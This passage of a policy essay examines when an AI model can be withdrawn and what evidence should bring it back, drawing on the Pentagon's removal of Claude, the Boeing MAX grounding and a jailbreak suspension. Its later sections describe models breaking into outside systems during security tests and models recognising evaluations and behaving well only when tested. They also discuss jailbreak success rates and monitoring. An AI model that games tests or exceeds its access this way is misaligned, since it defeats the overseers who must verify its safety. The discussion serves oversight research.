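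Many Italians also got around the ban. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index of search interest. Over the week, the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%. GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout.

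The Italian ban is therefore weak evidence for either side. It caused little disruption, but programmers had barely begun to rely on ChatGPT, and those who wanted it could often still access it. They could not do so if a provider switched a model off everywhere.

### The Pentagon without Claude

The US military's removal of Claude is a much better test, because the military already used the model in its daily work. Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and for a time the only large language model publicly known to run on them. It was also used inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that armed forces use to analyse intelligence and choose targets.

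After the dispute over how the military could use Claude, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Reuters' *Trump says he is directing federal agencies to cease use of Anthropic* (2026) reports a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and other agencies that used the products, but PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* mentions the six months only for the Pentagon. The phase-out deadline later moved twice.

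| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump gives his order, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sets a six-month limit, which would have ended on 27 August |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | A nearly identical memo restarts the 180 days, which now end on 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order to carry out the removal |
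| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules that the government's measures against Anthropic were unlawful |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk |
| Early October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

#### Exceptions and delays

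The March memo came from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. According to CBS News, it covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and only Davies could grant exceptions. The memo let a unit keep using Claude past the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for work that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative" (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). The unit also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

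The military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to something else, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). So the Pentagon kept using Claude in a war even though it had just labeled Claude a national security risk.

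A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that replacing Claude with another model was simple. But Palantir had built many of Maven's workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild parts of the software. Any replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in a story published by Air Force Times that certifying a new system in place of an old one could take 12 to 18 months.

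Users also had to change their habits. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, worried that staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong would keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones. This risk would be greatest in the first weeks, and a sudden withdrawal would expose every user to it at once.

Some people put off replacing Claude. Air Force Times quotes a Pentagon technologist who said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

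Contractors had trouble even finding where they used Claude. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought calls Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force's research laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to find and report every use of Claude, and another month to remove it.

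#### How it ended

On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports his claim that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to say the change had gone well. But BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved its intelligence analysis to other models.

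The courts did not stop the removal. The California judge, Rita Lin, found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", in the words of FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Her order permanently blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The appeals court in Washington, ruling on a designation under a different law, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

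The whole process took about seven months, roughly half the time Saunders had predicted for certification alone. The prediction may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have hurried the approvals. It is also unclear how much worse the work became in the meantime. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the gap can't be entirely due to the choice of model, because the official's work system also lacked agents and a connection to email.

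Still, the Pentagon's experience with Claude is the strongest evidence against the claim that an embedded model must stay. The Pentagon probably could not have dropped Claude overnight in March without endangering an operation, but by October it could do without the model. Michael blamed the earlier difficulty on relying on a single model. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), he recalled realising that the military might be badly exposed if the software failed or refused a request during a raid.

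The seven months were tolerable only because the government feared what Anthropic might do to Claude later and did not allege that the model was already causing harm. If officials had believed that it was corrupting target lists, they could hardly have left it in Maven until the summer.

### GPT-4o and the outage of June 2025

Users can also object to losing a model even when a newer one can do the same work. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they preferred GPT-4o's writing and others because they had come to treat it as a companion. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying users. Companies whose software used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API kept access throughout.

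No essential work seems to have stopped in those few days. The protest still changed the company's decision, which is worrying if the next withdrawal is for safety. Users may defend a model most strongly when it flatters them or encourages them to depend on it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. The extra six months had given most people time to switch models, though some still objected.

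Outages are closer to an emergency withdrawal, because users get no notice. On 10 June 2025 a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's chips from its network. According to the company's incident report, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about a quarter of requests from other companies' software failed at the worst point. The worst period lasted about six hours and covered much of the European working day.

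These figures count failed requests but don't measure how much work people lost. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2024) comes closer. It found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Some people evidently waited for it to return or did without the analysis. But most could expect it back the same day, so an outage is a poor guide to a withdrawal that lasts for weeks.

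### Whether people lose the skill

Handing work back to people works only if they can still do it. The best-known evidence that their skills may decline comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths on the screen. The AI was a specialised image-recognition tool, not a language model.

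The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

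The study does not prove that AI weakened the doctors' skills, because it did not assign patients at random and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The detection rate in examinations with AI was about 25%, which was also below the earlier figure. If AI helps at all, that suggests something else had changed too. A few months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose the ability to spot growths. They may instead have learned to wait for the software to mark them, a habit that might pass quickly once the software was permanently withdrawn.

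Even if deskilling explains the entire fall, withdrawing the AI would not force a hospital to stop performing colonoscopies. Doctors would miss adenomas in about 6 more patients in every 100, and some of those patients could develop cancer. This harm is serious and would build up unnoticed. The risk from withdrawal is greater for tasks that new staff have only ever done with AI, because they have no earlier skill to recover.

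### What banks have to prepare

Financial firms already have to plan for the loss of an important technology supplier. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a "critical or important function", the firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them, and test and review that plan. Firms must also test their continuity plans at least once a year.

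British rules require banks and insurers to identify the important business services they provide to customers and decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" circumstances. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises them, also expects them to have plans for leaving important suppliers. These should cover both a planned exit and a "stressed exit", meaning a sudden departure after a failure such as the supplier's insolvency.

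Both sets of rules can cover AI models, though neither was written for them. DORA defines technology services broadly enough to include a hosted model, but the strict duties apply only if the model supports a critical or important function, and the firm makes the initial judgement about that. A bank that uses Claude to decide which payments to block probably needs an exit strategy for it, while a bank that uses it to draft marketing emails does not. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there may be no supplier to exit from, but the bank still has to keep the service going.

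An emergency withdrawal would expose three gaps in these plans. DORA requires contracts for important services to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service, but a provider that had received a letter like Lutnick's could not do so. A bank may also depend on a model through another company's software, as the Pentagon's contractors did, and might not think of the model's provider as a supplier. Finally, each bank tests its plan separately, so fifty banks could name the same fallback provider and all pass their tests, even if that provider could not serve all fifty at once.

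A financial supervisor could easily check how many firms would move to the same fallback. DORA already requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, and supervisors could ask them to add each model they use and its fallback.

### Phasing a withdrawal

When people say that work "cannot pause", they often mean that pausing would be disruptive. Pentagon staff, for example, disliked Excel but used it. In the Iran operations, the claim was closer to literally true for the first month, then stopped being true as replacements arrived. Many pauses that seem impossible at first become possible with time, though still disruptive, so a withdrawal in stages can be practical where an immediate one is not.

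But a dangerous model goes on doing harm during the delay. Suppose that leaving it in service causes expected harm of h a day, and that switching it off after t days causes disruption worth D(t), which falls as users prepare. Waiting one more day is worthwhile only if

D(t) − D(t + 1) > h.

Suppose an immediate shutdown would cause $1 billion of disruption, and each day's notice removes 2% of whatever disruption remains. The first day of delay then avoids $20 million of disruption. If the model's expected harm is $1 million a day, the provider should wait about five months. If it is $50 million a day, the provider should switch the model off at once. In a real emergency nobody would know these amounts with much confidence, and some of the harm might be deaths. The calculation still shows that disruption alone can never justify keeping a model, because officials have to compare it with the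 harm of waiting.

A provider could also set different deadlines for different users. On the first day, it could cut off the public and all work that can wait, but keep the model running for a few named hospitals until they had a replacement. This makes sense if the danger is misuse by outsiders. If the model itself has become unreliable, hospitals should be among the first to stop using it.

The Pentagon's memo sets a reasonable test for such exceptions. The work must be essential, there must be no alternative, and the user must explain how they will limit the risk. In an emergency, though, there would be no time to read applications. Users who expect to need an exception should have to apply beforehand and renew the request every year, with evidence that they have looked for an alternative, so that they can't get an exception simply by failing to prepare.

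Advance notice helps only if people act on it. Most of the moves in Kim's study came too late, and those stalling at the Pentagon hoped they would never have to move. Providers could address this with brownouts, the short planned interruptions that engineers use before retiring a service. The model might be unavailable for an hour in the first week of a phase-out and for a whole day in the fourth. Each interruption would reveal uses nobody had listed while there was still time to replace them, and would persuade doubters that the deadline was real.

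### A working day without the model

The same method could show how much work really cannot pause. A regulator could pick dependent workflows at random from hospitals, banks and public agencies, and tell staff the week of the test but not the day. On that day the organisation would switch off the model and any fallback model, and staff would have to use ordinary software, work by hand, or postpone the work. An observer would have authority to restore the model if somebody was about to be hurt.

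The organisation would record how much work it finished compared with a normal day, how many mistakes it made and how long it took to clear the backlog. The most important number would be how often the observer had to step in, since that comes closest to counting the work that cannot stop. Some tests should last a week, because tired staff and growing backlogs may cause problems that would not appear in a single day. Repeating the tests every year with the same teams would show whether people were losing the skill. This would be better evidence than comparing different patients before and after a new tool arrived.

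The Pentagon should already have some of the answer for military work. Every unit that wanted to keep Claude past the deadline had to convince Davies that it had no viable alternative. The number of exceptions granted, and the number still in force in October, would roughly show how much of the work could not stop even with seven months' notice.

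## What evidence should withdraw a model, and what should bring it back

Officials should need more evidence to order a withdrawal when stopping work would do more harm. A reasonable suspicion may be enough if users can manage without the model for a month, but an order that would close hospital departments needs a much stronger case. Regulators grounded the MAX after two similar crashes, before anyone had proved the cause. The US government had Fable 5 withdrawn over a disputed jailbreak that had caused no publicly known harm.

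### Two crashes and one jailbreak

In March 2019 the FAA waited for data linking the two crashes, and its officials were frustrated that other countries did not wait, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

But the second crash was itself evidence that the MAX was dangerous. At 6,548 flights a week, the MAX made at most about 124,000 flights in the 19 weeks between the crashes. Suppose, using invented rates, that a sound new airliner crashes once in 2 million flights and a defective one once in 200,000. The chance of a crash in those 19 weeks is then about 6% for the sound aircraft and 46% for the defective one. An official who thought after the Lion Air crash that there was a 20% chance the MAX was still dangerous should have raised that to about 66% after the second crash. The matching flight paths of the two aircraft could only have strengthened the suspicion.

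The FAA probably made its worse mistake after the first crash. It finished its risk calculation on 3 December 2018, according to FlightGlobal, nearly four weeks after it had issued the revised procedure for pilots. It concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow that procedure and react within 10 seconds, the aviation news service AIN (2019) reported. Yet of the two crews that had faced the fault on the Lion Air aircraft, one had crashed. Neither crew had the new instructions, and two cases can't establish a rate, but they were a reason to doubt the 99%. If crews are the last protection, ten failures in 100 would mean ten times as many crashes as one in 100. The inspector general later found that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react in abnormal situations.

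A jailbreak is much weaker evidence than a crash, because people find jailbreaks in well-protected models too. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that probably no model can resist every jailbreak. Finding one therefore does little to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Officials need to know what the jailbreak unlocked, how easily other people could repeat it, and whether they could have got the same help elsewhere. The public evidence on these points did not justify emergency action against Fable 5.

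### The cost of each mistake

Officials can make two mistakes. They can withdraw a safe model, which disrupts its users for nothing, or leave a dangerous one in service. Let p be the probability that the model has the suspected flaw, H the harm a flawed model would do while people investigate, and W the cost of withdrawing it for the same period. Withdrawal may prevent only a share e of the harm, for example because attackers can use another model. It is worthwhile if

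peH > W, or p > W/(eH).

The table uses made-up numbers for a flaw that would do $10 billion of harm in a month.

| Model | Cost of a month's withdrawal | Share of harm prevented | Withdraw if the chance of a flaw is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little used | $50 million | 100% | 0.5% |
| Entrenched, with a good fallback | $500 million | 100% | 5% |
| Entrenched, with no good fallback | $6 billion | 100% | 60% |
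| Entrenched, with a fallback that mostly shares the flaw | $500 million | 10% | 50% |

If officials think there is a 20% chance of the flaw, they should withdraw either of the first two models but leave the others running while they look for a partial measure. Besides sparing customers some trouble, a good fallback lets officials act on a suspicion before anyone is harmed.

The June order is easier to justify by this arithmetic than by the quality of the evidence. Fable 5 was three days old, so withdrawing it caused little disruption, and a small chance of a very large harm could have been enough. But the share of harm prevented matters just as much. If weaker models could do everything the jailbreak had unlocked, that share was close to zero, and no probability of harm would have justified the order. If officials feared that a worse jailbreak would unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, the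 share was much higher.

W should also include the slower damage from a mistaken order, such as customers moving to models that nobody can withdraw. H may include deaths, which people will value differently. Officials who would rather not put a price on deaths can instead decide how many mistaken withdrawals they would accept to prevent one disaster.

The same threshold applies to bringing a model back. Suppose the evidence has raised the chance of a flaw to 60%. To bring it below 5%, the provider needs test results that are about 30 times more likely if the repair has worked than if it has failed. For the little-used model, with its threshold of 0.5%, the results have to be about 300 times more likely. A model that officials can withdraw on slight evidence therefore needs strong evidence to return, though waiting also does its users less harm.

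### How the MAX returned after 20 months

At the start of April 2019 the FAA expected Boeing's finished software within weeks. It approved the design on 17 November 2020, and the next day it lifted the grounding order and issued Airworthiness Directive 2020-24-02, which required repairs before the existing US aircraft could carry passengers again. The changes, set out in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) and its summary of the review, went well beyond the original fault:

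- MCAS now needs readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.
- MCAS can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and the pilot can always overcome its push with the control column alone.
- The aircraft's two flight-control computers check each other and stop mistaken commands to the stabilizer.
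- A warning that the sensors disagree now works on every MAX. Previously it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.
- Mechanics had to separate some of the wiring to the stabilizer, test both sensors, and have each aircraft complete a trial flight.
- Pilots had to train in a full simulator, and Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures.

Boeing added the cross-check between computers in response to a fault that had played no part in either crash. In June 2019 the FAA announced that it had found another potential risk, probably the rare computer failure described in its summary, which could move the stabilizer wrongly and leave the crew little time to react. Boeing submitted a new design that used both computers at once, and the FAA did not finish testing how that design handled failures until August 2020. If the FAA had accepted the repair it expected in April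 2019, the MAX might have returned to service with that fault.

The FAA says its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Only about 50 of those hours were the agency's own flight or simulator tests. Staff mostly analysed Boeing's work, including more than 4,000 hours of company testing. They also audited the software twice, watched crews from four airlines handle failures, and spent three days on certification flights. The agency's head, Steve Dickson, took the new training and flew the aircraft for two hours, which probably reassured passengers more than it informed engineers.

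Outsiders checked the FAA's work as well as Boeing's. A technical board reviewed the proposed repairs. Its members, some from NASA and the US Air Force, had played no part in approving the original MAX. The FAA resolved every issue that the board said had to be settled before the MAX returned to service. Experts from nine foreign regulators joined a separate review of the original approval, and Brazil, Canada and the European Union helped evaluate the new pilot training.

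The FAA also published its draft directive and received about 230 public submissions. Relatives of people killed on the Ethiopian flight were among those who objected to the basic design of MCAS, and several commenters wanted Boeing to remove it. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so it was acceptable for the system to switch itself off after a fault. Sensors will still fail, but a single failed sensor should no longer be able to bring down the aircraft.

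Even this review did not ensure that the MAX was free of faults. In April 2021 Boeing recommended that airlines temporarily stop flying some of the aircraft because a manufacturing problem could affect a backup power unit.

### The evidence for Fable 5's return

Anthropic had to prove much less to get Fable 5 back. It reported that its new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department stopped the model.

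A figure of 99% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the provider can suspend an account that keeps triggering the classifier. A more serious limitation is that the figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic blocked after somebody had found it. Boeing had to protect the MAX against any single sensor failure.

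This also led to more false alarms. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5 had a larger one than any earlier Claude model even before the suspension. Deciding whether to block a request is a much smaller version of deciding whether to withdraw a model, since either decision can stop something safe or allow something dangerous.

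Four weeks after the return, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported independent tests of what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The safeguards on Fable 5 and one rival model held, while those on the other two broke for under $300 each. Nobody withdrew those two models. That may be reasonable if they are less capable, since an attacker would gain less by jailbreaking them, but no published rule explains the difference in treatment.

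A provider can also monitor how a restored model is used. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude briefly assess the safety of each conversation after it replies. On Fable 5, this flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The comparison cannot reveal misuse that both systems missed, and a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. But good monitoring lets a provider restore a model with less certainty that the repair worked, because the provider will find out sooner if it failed.

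### Scoring a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, running from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
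- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Judging by Anthropic's own tests of weaker models, Amazon's jailbreak would probably have received that rating. Anthropic's scale treats the case in a way that is convenient for the company, although the reasoning is sound.

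The scale is weakened by its moving baseline. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for an old flaw that people have had years to repair, but less sense if several companies release models with the same new and dangerous ability, because a jailbreak of any one of them then adds little to what attackers can already do. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises a similar concern about companies that measure their risks against competitors', since all their standards could fall together. Also scoring each jailbreak against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2025, would reveal any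 such drift.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system in November 2026, which also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use. A shared score would give companies and officials a common basis for debate. Somebody would still have to decide which score justifies a withdrawal, and by the arithmetic above, that threshold should depend on how many people rely on the model.

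### When the model itself misbehaves

A misaligned model does things its developers did not intend and its users did not ask for, whereas a jailbreak needs a person who wants to misuse the model. Proving that a misaligned model has been fixed is much harder than proving that a jailbreak has been fixed.

Part of the difficulty is that knowing about a fault may not be enough to prevent harm. In summer 2026, Claude models got into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's tests and known problems.

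If a provider withdraws a model for bad behaviour, retrains it, and no longer sees that behaviour in tests, the repair may have worked. But the model may instead have detected the tests and behaved well only during them, or the retraining may have changed its behaviour only in situations that resemble the tests.

Both possibilities are realistic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) describes more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected. On narrow training, Anthropic researchers found in May 2026 that training a model on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate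 audits. Teaching it the reasons for good behaviour worked better. In December, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, still thought that alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations.

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate in situations like those tests is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 300,000 clean tests, that limit is one failure in 100,000. If the model recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those however it would behave in use, only the other 30,000 count, and the limit rises to one in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in use. Even a limit of one in 100,000 would allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a model that handles 100 million requests a day.

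A model may behave differently when it is being tested, which an aircraft does not do. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, because their software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. However, Volkswagen's engineers had written that software on purpose and could explain it once they were caught, while possibly nobody knows what a model is reacting to.

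### Whether faster testing solves the problem

Testers can run software millions of times without risking a crew, so they can examine it in far more situations than any regulator could examine an aircraft. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four security evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, draws on 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to make models misbehave. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

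Large-scale testing works well for a faulty classifier, because engineers can run a new one against every known attack, and thousands of variations, overnight. It is only partly sufficient for a misaligned model, which may behave differently when it recognises a test. Ten million tests that it recognises are worth little more than one, so the tests need to be harder to distinguish from real use. Testers can replay real conversations from before the withdrawal, with users' private details removed, and recreate the exact situation in which the model did harm. They can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, although Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

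Researchers could measure how far to trust such tests. One team would train a hidden fault into several copies of a model, and a second would try to remove it from each. A third team would decide which copies were fit to return, without knowing which repairs had worked or whether some copies had ever had a fault. The share of still-faulty copies it approved would directly estimate the rate of the most dangerous error, returning a faulty model to use. If experts approved one faulty copy in three, clean test results should not be enough to bring back a model that had done serious harm.

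The FAA's treatment of MCAS suggests another approach, which is to make the failure survivable. A provider could assume that the retrained model will sometimes misbehave, and restrict it to limit the damage. It might bring the model back without internet access, require a person to approve any irreversible action, and have a different model monitor its work. Some customers would find the restricted model useless, especially those who want agents that work alone for days, but it would be enough for many others, such as people who use a model to draft text.

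### What an agreed standard would need

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The White House is not releasing the framework to the public, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some of the tests may have to be secret, since a detailed description of a dangerous ability could help attackers, but the level of danger that triggers a withdrawal does not need to be. Companies' own policies are little help, because most promise only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision.

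A useful standard would require less evidence to withdraw a model that people can easily replace. To apply it in an emergency, officials would need to know beforehand roughly who depends on each major model and how well the fallbacks work. The standard should also count near misses. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, that is better evidence for withdrawing it than most jailbreaks are, even if nobody was hurt.

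Evidence also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone and lets the finders publish them after agreeing on the timing. But it does not pay for the reports, and the programme does not cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

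Within a couple of weeks of an emergency order, the authority should tell the provider which fault it suspects and which results would end the withdrawal. People who had no part in approving the model should run the tests, and they should keep some of the tests secret so that the provider cannot train the model to pass them. If the model passes, it could return to a small group of users first, under close monitoring, and the provider would have to withdraw it again if failures reached a stated rate.

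Testers may be unable to tell whether the repair of some misaligned models has worked. In that case, the provider should keep the model out of general service, even if it passes every test. An aircraft maker that has spent billions on a design could hardly accept that rule, but an AI company usually has a successor in training within months.
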